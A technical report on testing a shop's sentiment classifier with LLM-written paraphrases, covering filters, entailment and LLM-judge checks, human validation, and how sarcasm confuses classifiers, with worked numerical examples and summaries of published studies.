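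Chataigner and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make their results reproducible, while *Perturb Your Data* describes generating ten paraphrases at ten different temperatures. A tester who uses 0 has to ask for all five paraphrases in one request, because five separate requests would return nearly the same text. Lunardi and colleagues saw no sign that asking for them together makes the later ones stranger, since average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first paraphrase and the fifth. A pilot with 20 reviews at two or three temperatures will show which setting gives enough variety without breaking the rules.

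### Removing near-copies and keeping records

Near-copies make a classifier look more stable than it is. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a simple filter, which keeps a paraphrase only if its word overlap with the original is below 0.65. One way to compute overlap is to divide the number of different words that the two texts share by the number that appear in either. For the seed "The battery lasts two days, which is more than I expected", the rewordings from the start of this report score as follows:

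| Paraphrase | Shared words | Words in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery goes two days between charges, longer than I thought it would. | 6 | 18 | 0.33 |
| I expected less, but the battery lasts two days. | 7 | 13 | 0.54 |
| The battery lasts two days, which is more than I'd expected. | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |

The filter would remove only the last one. Testers should not apply it to controlled changes, which may deliberately differ by a single word. It also favours heavier rewriting, which is more likely to alter the sentiment, so testers should set the threshold before running the classifier and report it.

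For each paraphrase, the tester should record:

- the seed input, its group and the kind of change requested
- the generator's exact version and the date
- the full instruction, the temperature and any random seed, which is a number that fixes the generator's random choices
- the unedited output and the paraphrase's position in it
- the reason for any removal

The record should also include refusals, because a model refuses some kinds of seed text more often than others. GPT-4o mini refused to paraphrase only 31 of the roughly 53,000 questions that Lunardi and colleagues gave it, typically because of explicit language or sensitive content. If the seeds were customer reviews, the same tendency would remove some of the angriest ones.

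### Fresh paraphrases at each evaluation

A tester can keep one set of paraphrases or generate new ones for every evaluation. Frank and Afli chose new ones because developers who tune a system on a fixed test for long enough can raise its score without improving it in general. Their study tested embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers that other programs can use for tasks such as classification. Gemma 3 paraphrased each dataset six times with different random seeds.

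Performance fell most on classification. On a set of customer questions to a bank, the average accuracy of five embedding models fell by 5.8 percentage points. Each model's results had a standard deviation of less than half a point across the six runs, so one unlucky batch does not explain the fall. Frank and Afli suspect that classification depends heavily on keywords, which paraphrasing removes. Some of the fall may also come from faulty paraphrases, since only language models had judged the English ones.

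The shop would need people to check every new batch of paraphrases. A practical compromise is to compare versions of the classifier on the same checked set, and to generate and check a new set occasionally. If a new version does better only on the old set, the developers have probably tuned it to that set.

### Changes in feeling and style

Language models can soften offensive language when they paraphrase it. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), experts classified sentences before and after GPT-4o mini paraphrased them. The category stayed the same for 87.1% of polite sentences, 51.8% of informal ones, 37.9% of derogatory ones and 15.6% of those with taboo language. About half of the taboo sentences became informal. A model may therefore turn a review that calls a phone "complete crap" into a remark about poor quality. Both versions are negative, but the milder one could be much closer to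 the classifier's decision boundary.

Longer texts can become more emotional instead. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared revisions by students and language models of 86 essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote their drafts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after comments from experts. Three language models from different companies revised the same drafts, with and without those comments. The researchers then counted the words that an emotion dictionary lists as positive or negative. In the models' general revisions, positive language increased by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. The students' revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%.

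Part of that increase may be a side effect of a more formal style. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and words such as "the" and "a" by 25% to 50%, which would make other kinds of words a larger share of the text. But some edits clearly changed what the writer meant. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, dropped "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently". Even when asked for minimal edits, the models increased adjectives by 40% to 87%.

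Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, found a small shift in the other direction. They had language models improve argumentative texts, including essays from the same student collection, and automatically scored the sentiment of each text on a scale from -100% to +100%. With a version of Llama 3.1, the average score fell from +13.18% to +11.39%. Scores fell by more than a fifth of their original value for 46% of the texts and rose by that much for 27%. Huber and Niklaus describe the results as more negative in one place and more neutral in another. The average fits both descriptions, because a positive score that falls slightly moves closer to both zero and the negative end of the scale.

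The first study measured positive and negative words separately, while the second measured overall sentiment. An essay can gain both kinds of words with little change in its overall score. The results still seem to conflict on direction, since positive words increased more than negative ones in the first study, but the overall score fell in the second. Both studies used the same collection of essays, so the choice of essays cannot fully explain this, but they used different language models and instructions. Both asked for improvements, which gives a model more freedom than a request for a paraphrase.

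Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, did ask for paraphrases. They had a GPT model reword true and false news about COVID-19, and a sentiment classifier gave each text a positive score $P$ and a negative score $N$. They measured the shift as

$$S = (P_{\text{original}} - N_{\text{original}}) - (P_{\text{paraphrase}} - N_{\text{paraphrase}})$$

The shift was larger than 0.5 in either direction for 6.86% of the paraphrases. It was larger than 1 for 0.45%, which is possible only if the balance changed from positive to negative or the reverse. BERTScore measures similarity by comparing words according to their meaning in context. Many paraphrases with a shifted sentiment still scored highly on it, so a high score does not guarantee that the sentiment stayed the same.

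But these percentages are hard to interpret, because a classifier measured the shift and may have reacted to the wording instead of the sentiment. The same problem affects the sentiment scores in CLEAR and in the study of financial sentences. In that study, neutral sentences kept their label less reliably than positive or negative ones. If the classifier was right, rewriting made some neutral sentences positive or negative, the opposite of a drift towards neutral.

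The way developers train language models may explain some of the flattening. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) found that training on human preferences reduced the variation in the sentiment of summaries by 30% to 40%. They mainly blame a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version, but this explanation is less convincing than the finding because the earlier version wrote the more emotional summaries. The finding also may not apply fully to paraphrases, which, unlike summaries, should keep all of the original content.

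Because the direction of the shift varies with the model, the text and the request, a tester cannot correct for it by adjusting the results. People have to check the paraphrases, especially for neutral and strongly worded reviews.

### Choosing generators and adding human paraphrases

The tester should use at least two generators from different developers and report their results separately, because the rate of label changes depends partly on how heavily a generator rewrites. Frank and Afli used Gemma 3 for their main results but compared it with two other generators in a small trial on one dataset. Gemma 3 had changed the most words in their earlier comparison, and its paraphrases caused the largest drop for four of the five embedding models.

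If the classifier is itself a prompted language model, it should not generate the paraphrases used to test it. Chataigner and colleagues tested none of the models they used as generators. Lunardi and colleagues generated their paraphrases with GPT-4o mini and also tested it, and it was among the most consistent models. That may be because it was one of the stronger models, but its own phrasing may also have been easier for it to handle.

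Using several generators does not remove the habits they share. Abdulhai and colleagues tested three models from different companies, and all three shifted the essays in a similar direction. The tester should therefore also have people paraphrase some of the reviews, following the same rules and without help from a language model.

For the shop, a test could start with 200 plain reviews. Two language models could each write five paraphrases of every review, for a total of 2,000, and people could write two more for each of 50 reviews. Suppose the classifier changes its label for 20% of the models' paraphrases of those 50 reviews but only 5% of the human ones. The tester should then check whether the models changed more words or altered the tone, and should not assume that the classifier would be that unstable with real customers.

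## Checking that the paraphrases keep the label

Some of the 2,000 paraphrases for the shop will break the specification, however carefully the tester words the instruction. If a paraphrase turns a satisfied customer into a disappointed one, the classifier should change its label, but the test will count that change as a failure.

### How often the test is at fault

Cho and colleagues studied how common such false alarms are. They ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 kinds of change, from typos to paraphrases, on sentiment and three other language tasks. The models violated the expected relation in 18% of all tests and in 25% of the 75,424 sentiment tests.

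Three of the researchers then divided 967 violations among themselves, inspected them by hand, and judged 62% to be real faults. They had picked three violations from every combination of model, task and kind of change, so rare kinds counted as much as common ones. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of the share of real faults among all violations, or among those in the sentiment task.

The most common cause of false alarms was a rewrite that changed the text too much or too little. A typo generator, for example, turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Cho and colleagues also warn that replacing "great" with "superb" may rightly raise a sentiment score, though it would not change any of the shop's three labels. Other false alarms arose because the program that compared outputs sometimes failed to match two ways of saying "unknown". Sentiment tests had fewer of these comparison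 errors because their outputs are easy to compare, so the paraphrases are the main thing to check when testing a sentiment classifier.

Repeating a test does not expose a bad paraphrase, because a paraphrase that reverses the customer's opinion does so on every run. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of the tests that raised a false alarm because of a faulty paraphrase, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the tests that found real faults.

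### How invalid paraphrases distort a comparison

Let $v$ be the share of paraphrases that are valid, $f$ the rate of label changes on valid paraphrases, and $g$ the rate on invalid ones. The test measures a mixture:

$$\text{observed change rate} = v f + (1 - v)\,g$$

The tester wants to know $f$. Suppose the generator makes more mistakes with sarcastic reviews than with plain ones, and the classifier changes its label for 80% of the invalid paraphrases in both groups:

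| | Plain | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Valid share, $v$ | 95% | 75% |
| Change rate on valid paraphrases, $f$ | 4% | 10% |
| Change rate on invalid paraphrases, $g$ | 80% | 80% |
| Observed change rate | 7.8% | 27.5% |

The true gap between the groups is 6 percentage points, but the test shows a gap of almost 20. About half of the label changes for plain reviews are false alarms, as are almost three quarters of those for sarcastic reviews.

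Invalid paraphrases also penalise accurate classifiers. If a rewrite has reversed the customer's opinion, an accurate classifier will change its prediction, which raises $g$. A classifier that changed its prediction on only half of these rewrites would have an observed rate of 20% on the sarcastic reviews instead of 27.5%, even though it was no more stable on the valid paraphrases.

In principle, the tester could estimate $v$ and $g$ from a sample and solve for $f$:

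$$f = \frac{\text{observed change rate} - (1 - v)\,g}{v}$$

But a small error in the estimate of $v$ changes $f$ a lot. For the sarcastic reviews, an estimate of 70% for $v$ would give an $f$ of 5%, and an estimate of 80% would give 14.4%. With a random sample of 100 paraphrases, we can estimate $v$ only to within about 8 points either way. It is safer to find the invalid paraphrases and remove them.

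### Similarity and entailment

The cheapest check of meaning runs both texts through an embedding model and computes the cosine of the angle between the two resulting lists of numbers:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A similarity near 1 means the embedding model represents the texts in nearly the same way. The tester discards paraphrases below some threshold because they differ too much from the original. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) studied systems that outline whatever object a user describes in an image. One program paraphrased "the sauce" as a riddle about "the component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish". Language models accepted paraphrases like this, so the researchers added a similarity threshold of 0.825 to remove them. The right threshold depends on the embedding model.

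Similarity scores are a poor way to detect negation. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as highly similar. The phone reviews ending "more than I expected" and "less than I expected" have the same problem because they differ by only one word.

An entailment model is better at catching reversals because it estimates how likely one text is to contradict the other, as well as how likely it is to follow from it. Running it in both directions also catches additions and omissions. "The battery lasts two days" follows from "The battery lasts two days and the camera is superb", but not the other way round, so the pair fails. The two-way check also rejects paraphrases that differ only in harmless details, which is why Srikanth and colleagues found it unsuitable for their label-preserving paraphrases.

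Entailment concerns what must be true if a text is true, so two texts can entail each other but differ in tone. "Great, a phone that needs charging before lunch" and "This phone needs charging before lunch" report the same fact, so an entailment model could accept the second as a paraphrase of the first even though it has lost the sarcasm.

Some filters test only for contradiction, which is an even weaker check. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrasing model to reword financial news so that a sentiment classifier changed its label. They accepted a rewording only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.8 and its estimated probability of contradicting the original was below 0.2. Three of the researchers then judged rewordings of 41 sentences without knowing which method had produced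 them.

All the texts compared here had passed the same filters and changed the classifier's prediction. The original label was still correct for only 59% of the trained model's rewordings and 50% of the texts from a rival attack that edited individual words. Before the special training, the same paraphrasing model kept the correct label every time, though it produced successful rewordings for only 18 of the 41 sentences. The sample is small, but it suggests that filters become much less reliable when a generator is rewarded for changing the classifier's prediction.

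### Language-model judges

A language model can check things that similarity and entailment scores don't measure, such as whether a paraphrased joke is still a joke. The tester gives the model the original text, the paraphrase and the specification, and asks whether the paraphrase keeps the label.

Zinkovich and colleagues tested two such judges on 310 pairs that people had labelled valid or invalid. With the most detailed of three prompts, the model Qwen3 accepted 95% of the valid pairs, but 47% of the pairs it accepted were invalid. The published rates imply that 199 of the 310 pairs were invalid and that Qwen3 accepted about 93 of them. Adding the similarity threshold and a rule against changes to capitals or final punctuation cut that number to about 46, but raised the share of valid pairs rejected from 5% to 15%.

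These pairs were unusually difficult because they came from programs that searched for damaging rewordings. Some were invalid only because of capitals or punctuation, which rarely affect sentiment. If the same judge screened an ordinary batch in which 95% of the paraphrases were valid, and still accepted 47% of the invalid ones, about 97% of the paraphrases it accepted would be valid. The share of accepted paraphrases that are valid therefore depends heavily on the batch, so a tester learns more from the share of invalid paraphrases that the judge accepts.

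*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a way to measure this. The tester gives the judge some texts rewritten to reverse the correct label, which the judge should reject, and some faithful paraphrases, which should get the same score as the original. The shop can use its must-change pairs as the reversed texts. It should also include subtler failures, such as a softened insult or an explained joke, because a judge that catches a reversal like "less than I expected" may still miss those.

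The judge should not be the model that wrote the paraphrases. If a model misses the sarcasm in a review, it may write a literal paraphrase and then approve it for the same reason. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, used GPT-4o for both jobs when they tested how language models respond to altered benchmark questions. GPT-4o found that 99.8% of the cases it judged, across all kinds of edit, kept the information needed for the answer. Most of the edits may well have been sound, but a judge that made the same mistakes as the generator would also produce a high pass rate.

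The results from Zinkovich and colleagues give only weak evidence of such a bias. Qwen3 had written some of the pairs it judged. With the simplest prompt, 48% of the pairs it accepted were valid, compared with 63% for a Llama-based judge that had written none of them. But the Llama judge also rejected 36% of the valid pairs. With the most detailed prompt, the share of accepted pairs that were valid was almost the same for the two judges, at 53% and 55%. Using a judge from a different developer is still an easy precaution.

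A paraphrased review can keep its correct label but become easier to classify, and even a perfect judge of labels would miss this. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 0.4%, compared with 6.5% for typos and similar edits. They suggest that the model may cope well with paraphrases, or that GPT-4o's rewording may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Comparing the results with those for human paraphrases is a better way to detect this problem than checking each pair.

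### A pipeline built for factual questions

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, combined several of these checks to test whether 13 language models answer reworded questions consistently. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Some of its instructions asked for neutral changes, such as reordering clauses, and others asked for a particular tone, such as formal, casual or confident. A paraphrase had to pass three filters:

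1. **Word overlap below 0.8.** They divided the number of shared words by the number of words in the shorter text.
2. **Approval by a judge.** GPT-4.1-mini answered yes or no to whether the two texts had the same meaning and could replace each other. The prompt also ruled out changes to constraints or sentiment.
3. **Entailment in both directions.** A separate entailment model had to support each direction with a score of at least 0.75.

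The overlap filter only removes near-copies. It divides by the length of the shorter text, which makes short paraphrases look more like copies, so "I expected less, but the battery lasts two days" scores 0.78 and barely passes.

Five people then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 94.6% from the harder MATH-500. For the factual questions, agreement was 96.9% on SimpleQA and 98.0% on TruthfulQA. Average agreement over all the pairs was about 95%.

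That is a good result, but it may not be good enough for testing a stable classifier. In the plain-reviews example, about half of the label changes were false alarms, although 95% of the paraphrases were valid. A few invalid paraphrases matter more when real label changes are rare.

The agreement figures also do not show that the pipeline would detect a change of tone. Its judge had instructions to reject changes of sentiment, but the people who validated it only had to decide whether two questions asked the same thing. That is reasonable for factual questions. A casual and a confident version of "What is the capital of France?" have the same answer, so Faghih and colleagues could vary the tone deliberately. In a review, however, a change of tone can change the label. Making "I suppose the camera is decent" more confident gives "The camera is decent", which could move it from neutral to positive.

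The shop would therefore need to change the judge's question. Instead of asking whether two reviews are interchangeable, it should ask:

- Would a reader give both reviews the same label under the specification?
- Does each opinion in the original appear in the paraphrase, directed at the same thing and with similar strength?
- Has the paraphrase added an opinion?
- If the original is sarcastic or unclear, is the paraphrase sarcastic or unclear in the same way?

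Separate answers also show the tester which rule the generator breaks most often.

### Filters that discard good paraphrases

A stricter filter removes more invalid paraphrases, but it usually removes more valid ones too. Alkaeed and colleagues generated 2,000 rewordings of medical exam questions and kept the 1,776 that at least two of three entailment models accepted in both directions, with a threshold of 0.85. Two language-model judges then rejected 23 of these, but a clinician reviewed the rejections and reinstated 8, about a third. The clinician did not review the 224 rewordings that failed the entailment check, which may include more valid ones.

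Faghih and colleagues tried requiring a second judge to approve each paraphrase. On the school mathematics problems, human agreement rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%, and their main findings about consistency held. But with GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.4 to 4.4. People had disagreed with the original pipeline on only 7.6% of pairs, or about 0.6 paraphrases per question, so most of the four that the second judge removed were probably valid. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the average fell only to 7.3.

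Rejecting valid paraphrases can make the measured rate of label changes too low, because a judge is more likely to reject paraphrases that are hard to interpret, and the classifier is probably more likely to get those wrong. Random rejections would only waste effort. Suppose half of the valid sarcastic paraphrases are easy, with a 4% chance of changing the classifier's label, and half are hard, with a 16% chance. The true rate of label changes is 10%. If the judge accepts 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, the measured rate falls to about 8%.

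This error makes the classifier look more stable, while invalid paraphrases make it look less stable, and a tester can't rely on the two cancelling out. The tester should report how many paraphrases each filter removed from each group of reviews, and have people read a sample of the rejected ones. If the judge rejects 5% of the plain paraphrases and 40% of the sarcastic ones, the remaining sarcastic paraphrases may no longer represent their group.

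### Human readers

The most direct check is to ask people what label each text should have. Each reader should see only one version of a review and not know how the classifier labelled it. Someone who sees the original next to its paraphrase knows what the paraphrase is supposed to mean, and may read sarcasm or hesitation into it that a new reader would miss.

One reader per text is not enough, because readers' mistakes can look like changes of label. Suppose there are two possible labels and each reader chooses the correct one 90% of the time. If one person labels the original and another labels a faithful paraphrase, they will disagree 18% of the time. With three readers per text and a majority vote, the two labels will differ about 5% of the time, and with five readers about 2%. These figures assume that readers make mistakes independently. If a review is confusing, many readers may make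 the same mistake or split evenly, and adding readers will help less.

People can disagree much more about whether two texts are paraphrases. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 500 question pairs from Quora. The same four annotators scored every pair from -5 to +5 for how far they considered the questions paraphrases, and briefly explained each score. They gave "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" scores of -1, -3, 5 and 4. Two annotators leaned towards no and two gave a strong yes, so the average of 1.25 would suggest a weak yes that none of them gave.

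Annotators would probably disagree less about the shop's paraphrases than about the Quora pairs, which were not rewrites made to a specification. But the example shows why a tester should not rely on one person's idea of a paraphrase. It also shows the advantage of asking about the label, since a sentiment classifier should label both alien questions neutral whether or not annotators consider them paraphrases.

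Two quite different reviews can share a label. After the readers have labelled the texts separately, someone else should therefore compare each original with its paraphrase to check whether the paraphrase has added an opinion, dropped one, or applied one to something else.

Having three people read each of the shop's 2,000 paraphrases would take 6,000 readings, plus those for the original reviews. The tester can reduce this number by checking every paraphrase that changed the classifier's label and a random sample of the rest. The tester should mix the two groups, because readers who know they are looking at apparent failures may look harder for reasons to excuse the classifier.

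In the earlier example, 1,000 sarcastic paraphrases would produce 275 label changes, 200 of them on invalid paraphrases. Removing those 200 leaves 75 label changes among 800 paraphrases, or 9.4%. This is slightly below the true rate of 10% because the total still includes 50 invalid paraphrases that did not change the label. For 1,000 plain paraphrases, removing 40 of the 78 label changes in the same way gives a rate of 4.0%. If the readers make no mistakes, checking only the 353 paraphrases that changed the label, instead of all 2,000, reduces the apparent gap between the groups from almost 20 percentage points to 5.4, compared with a true gap of 6. The random selection of unchanged paraphrases then shows whether many invalid ones remain.

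## Why sarcasm misleads sentiment classifiers

Sarcastic reviews would be a hard test for the shop's classifier even if every paraphrase were valid. The classifier judges a review from its words alone, and in a sarcastic review those words often express the opposite of the customer's opinion.

### What counts as sarcasm

Maynard and Greenwood (2014), in *Who cares about sarcastic tweets?*, call a statement sarcastic if the writer intends the opposite of what it literally means, as in "I love walking to work in the rain". *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026), a study of Turkish forum posts, uses a wider definition in which the intended meaning reverses, distorts or otherwise differs from the literal one. The wider definition fits remarks such as "It's not like I wanted to eat breakfast anyway", which Maynard and Greenwood use to show that sarcasm doesn't always reverse the sentiment.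 The writer is annoyed, but the literal statement isn't positive either.

Verbal irony also means saying one thing and meaning another. Some researchers treat sarcasm as a kind of verbal irony and others keep the two apart, but the distinction rarely matters for sentiment. Situational irony, by contrast, is an event that turns out contrary to expectation, such as a fire station burning down, and a writer can report it literally. Only 2 of the 257 tweets that Maynard and Greenwood collected with the hashtag #irony were clear cases of verbal irony, so a tester who searches for that tag will mostly find the wrong kind of text.

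Sarcasm can also be intended or perceived. Intended sarcasm is what the writer meant, which only the writer can confirm. Perceived sarcasm is what readers see in the text. A reader can miss a joke, or see one in "Best phone I have ever owned!!!" when the customer was sincere. The shop's label follows the customer's intended meaning, but only as far as a reader can recover it from the review, and readers sometimes disagree. Metin and Keküllüoğlu had three people label each post, and the labelers' agreement on sarcasm was 0.66 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.76 on whether the post was hateful.

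### How the cues conflict

Shroff gives "Oh great, another Monday" as an example of a negative remark in positive words. A reader can work out the meaning like this:

1. "Great" is praise.
2. The thing it praises is the start of another working week, which most people dislike.
3. The praise doesn't fit, so the writer probably doesn't mean it.
4. "Oh" and "another" sound weary, which supports reading the remark as a complaint.

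The second step depends on knowledge that is not in the text. "Great, a phone that needs charging before lunch" is a complaint only to someone who knows that a phone's charge usually lasts longer than a morning. Such knowledge varies between places. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes a benchmark on which models did worse on varieties of English from countries where it is mainly a second language than on varieties such as British English. The gap was largest for sarcasm.

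A classifier does not have to follow these steps. It may simply add up the evidence for each label. With two labels, the positive score that softmax produces depends only on the difference $s$ between the two raw scores:

$$p_{\text{positive}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose a simple classifier calculates $s$ by adding a weight for each cue: +1.6 for "great", +1.0 for "good", −0.6 for "another Monday", −0.9 for "oh" before praise, and −0.3 for an exclamation mark.

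| Wording | $s$ | Positive score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh great, another Monday! | −0.2 | 0.45 | Negative |
| Oh great, another Monday. | 0.1 | 0.52 | Positive |
| Great, another Monday! | 0.7 | 0.67 | Positive |
| Oh good, another Monday! | −0.8 | 0.31 | Negative |

Most readers would take all four as complaints, but the classifier gets two of them wrong. Dropping "oh" or the exclamation mark removes evidence of sarcasm but leaves the praise. Toning down the exaggeration from "great" to "good" has the opposite effect here because it weakens the praise.

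The same edits could have the opposite effect on another classifier. Maynard and Greenwood note that sarcastic writers normally choose an emphatic word like "excellent" over a mild one like "good". A classifier that had learned this might treat strong praise for a dull event as a sign of sarcasm, so the milder word would raise its positive score. If a classifier gave "great" extra weight because of the exclamation mark, dropping the mark would lower the score. Language models often remove such details when they paraphrase, so the shop's sarcastic paraphrases will contain many such changes.

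A mismatch between a tweet's words and its emoji is not a reliable sign of sarcasm. *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* (2026) compares VADER's sentiment label for a tweet's words with the usual sentiment of its main emoji. The two sentiments matched in 55.3% of sarcastic tweets and 60.8% of the others. Some of the mismatches must come from VADER's mistakes, but a classifier that treated every mismatch as sarcasm would mislabel many sincere tweets.

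Detecting sarcasm is not enough to label a text correctly. In one tweet that Maynard and Greenwood discuss, the writer is unhappy about waking at 5:15 and adds "#greatstart #sarcasm". Only "great start" is sarcastic, so reversing the sentiment of the whole tweet would turn a complaint into praise. They wrote rules for deciding which part to reverse and added them to a word-list classifier. On tweets with a sarcasm hashtag, the share of detected opinions that it labelled correctly rose from 27% to 77%, which is consistent with 12 and 34 out of 44 sentences. This improvement mainly shows how badly a literal reading does, because people had labelled 62 of the 68 opinionated sentences in the collection negative, and always answering "negative" would have worked better still.

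Sarcasm could lower a classifier's accuracy, lower its confidence, or make its labels change more often when someone rewords the text. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a classifier can mislabel a sarcastic review with high confidence and in every wording. Nearly all the research concerns accuracy.

### How sarcasm became a separate test

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same texts. For the 2014 contest on Twitter sentiment, *SemEval-2014 Task 9*, Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues (2014) added a small set of tweets whose writers had tagged them #sarcasm. They mixed these with the other test tweets so the teams could not treat them specially.

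The systems had to label each tweet positive, negative or neutral. The organisers scored them by averaging their F1 scores for positive and negative tweets. F1 for positive tweets combines the share of tweets labelled positive that really were positive with the share of positive tweets that the system found. The winning system scored 70.96 on 1,853 ordinary tweets but 56.50 on the sarcastic ones, and the runner-up fell from 70.14 to 46.66. The best score on the sarcastic tweets was 58.16, from the system that came fourth overall.

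There were only 86 sarcastic tweets, so a system that labels about 55% of them correctly has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way. The F1 scores are unlikely to be more precise than that, so the gap between 58.16 and 56.50 is too small to be meaningful. Most teams' scores fell sharply, but they all used the same 86 tweets, so an unusually hard sample could explain the drop.

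The labels are also open to question. Rosenthal and colleagues expected sarcasm to reverse a tweet's sentiment, but the annotators, who had not seen the #sarcasm tag, labelled 33 of the 86 tweets positive, 40 negative and 13 neutral. Some of the 33 may be friendly teasing, but others may be complaints that the annotators took literally. A system that correctly labelled any such complaints negative would have lost points.

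In another part of the contest, systems labelled a marked word or phrase instead of the whole tweet. The winner's score fell less there, from 86.63 on ordinary tweets to 77.13 on sarcastic ones, and one system scored higher on the sarcastic tweets. An example from the organisers suggests a reason. In "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday", the annotation marks "Thanks" as positive and the tweet as negative, so a system that reads the tweet literally would label only the word correctly.

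A year later, Ghosh, Li and colleagues (2015) ran *SemEval-2015 Task 11*, a contest on sarcasm, irony and metaphor, with 8,000 training tweets and 4,000 test tweets. Systems had to rate each tweet's sentiment from −5 to +5. This time most teams did well on sarcasm and irony but had more trouble with metaphors and ordinary tweets.

A change in the training data may explain why this seems to contradict the 2014 result. The organisers had found 5,000 of the 8,000 training tweets by searching for sarcasm, and those tweets had an average rating of −2.25. They also left hashtags such as #sarcasm in the text, so a system could learn to rate a tagged tweet at about −2 from the hashtag alone. The rankings fit this explanation, because skill with sarcastic tweets did little to separate the ten best teams. Their overall rank had a correlation of 0.94 with their rank on metaphors, but only 0.54 with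 their rank on sarcasm and 0.38 with their rank on irony.

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) trained four classifiers, including BERT, on six English datasets and collected the test sentences that all four got wrong. After they removed sentences whose original labels were mistaken, 836 remained. They marked these for features that might have caused the errors, often several per sentence.

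| Feature | Errors with it | BERT, trained on sentences | BERT, trained on phrases too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed praise and criticism | 185 | 21.2% | 26.5% |
| Non-standard spelling | 180 | 40.3% | 43.5% |
| Idioms | 132 | 13.7% | 23.1% |
| Negation | 97 | 23.9% | 38.6% |
| World knowledge | 81 | 14.9% | 21.6% |
| Sarcasm or irony | 58 | 20.8% | 18.8% |

Sarcasm has a far lower count than mixed opinions in this table, but it isn't necessarily easier to classify. The counts depend on how common each feature is, and Barnes and colleagues did not count the sarcastic sentences that the classifiers got right.

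The last two columns come from a separate experiment with film reviews. One version of BERT was trained on labelled sentences, and another was also trained on labels for the phrases inside them. The phrase labels raised overall accuracy on the hard sentences from 23.0% to 31.1%, with a large gain on negation but none on irony. This makes sense, because phrase labels can teach a classifier how "not" changes "good", but combining the words in "Oh great, another Monday" doesn't turn the praise into a complaint. Accuracy on irony fell from 20.8% to 18.8%, but that fits a change from 10 to 9 correct answers out of 48. The overall gain also partly reflects how the test sentences were selected, since many of the 836 were included because BERT had failed on them after training on sentence labels.

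### Accuracy depends on the training data

Bhargava, Radaideh and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample in *On the Impact of Language Nuances on Sentiment Analysis*. Two people labelled tweets about nuclear power for sarcasm and sentiment, and the researchers kept the 5,929 tweets that both people had given the same sentiment label. About 43% of these were sarcastic. Three language models with about 7 billion parameters each classified the tweets after training on either other tweets about nuclear power or tweets about many topics.

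The published figures cover the sarcastic tweets and the whole set. The last column shows the accuracy on the remaining tweets, calculated from those figures and the 43% share.

| Training tweets | Model | Sarcastic tweets | All tweets | Other tweets (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Falcon | 31.3% | 50.2% | about 64% |
| Nuclear power | Llama 2 | 36.9% | 52.5% | about 64% |
| Nuclear power | Mistral | 35.2% | 51.9% | about 64% |
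| Many topics | Falcon | 61.5% | 43.9% | about 31% |
| Many topics | Llama 2 | 73.6% | 48.0% | about 29% |
| Many topics | Mistral | 60.2% | 41.3% | about 27% |

The models with general training did much better on sarcastic tweets but much worse on the others, and were less accurate overall. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that varied training data helps a model deal with sarcasm. But most of the sarcastic tweets were negative, so a model that labelled too many tweets negative would produce the same pattern without recognising any sarcasm.

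The labels may also explain the low scores after training on the nuclear tweets. Those labels came from a vote among seven automatic tools, including VADER. If the tools labeled sarcastic tweets by their literal meaning, the models learned to do the same.

In a third experiment, the models trained on some of the human-labelled tweets and slightly altered copies of them. Their accuracy was 84% to 86% on unseen sarcastic tweets, compared with 77% to 82% on all unseen tweets. The researchers credit the altered copies, but they report no comparison with training on the original tweets alone. Either way, sarcasm need not lower accuracy if a classifier has trained on similar human-labelled examples. However, the models may only have learned that sarcastic tweets about nuclear power are usually complaints, so they could still misclassify a sarcastic tweet meant as praise.

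### Newer models

Some language models classify sincere text as sarcastic. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026) tested whether two small commercial models could identify ironic tweets. With a simple prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled almost every tweet ironic and correctly classified only 6% of those that were not. Prompting it to reason step by step raised that to 38%. GPT-4o mini did better, but reasoning could introduce errors. Without reasoning, it correctly classified a basketball fan's sincere remark that a trade was "kind of amazing". With reasoning, it gave a plausible argument that the remark was ironic. With the best prompts, the two models had F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.76 on irony, compared with 0.95 and 0.93 on the sentiment of film reviews.

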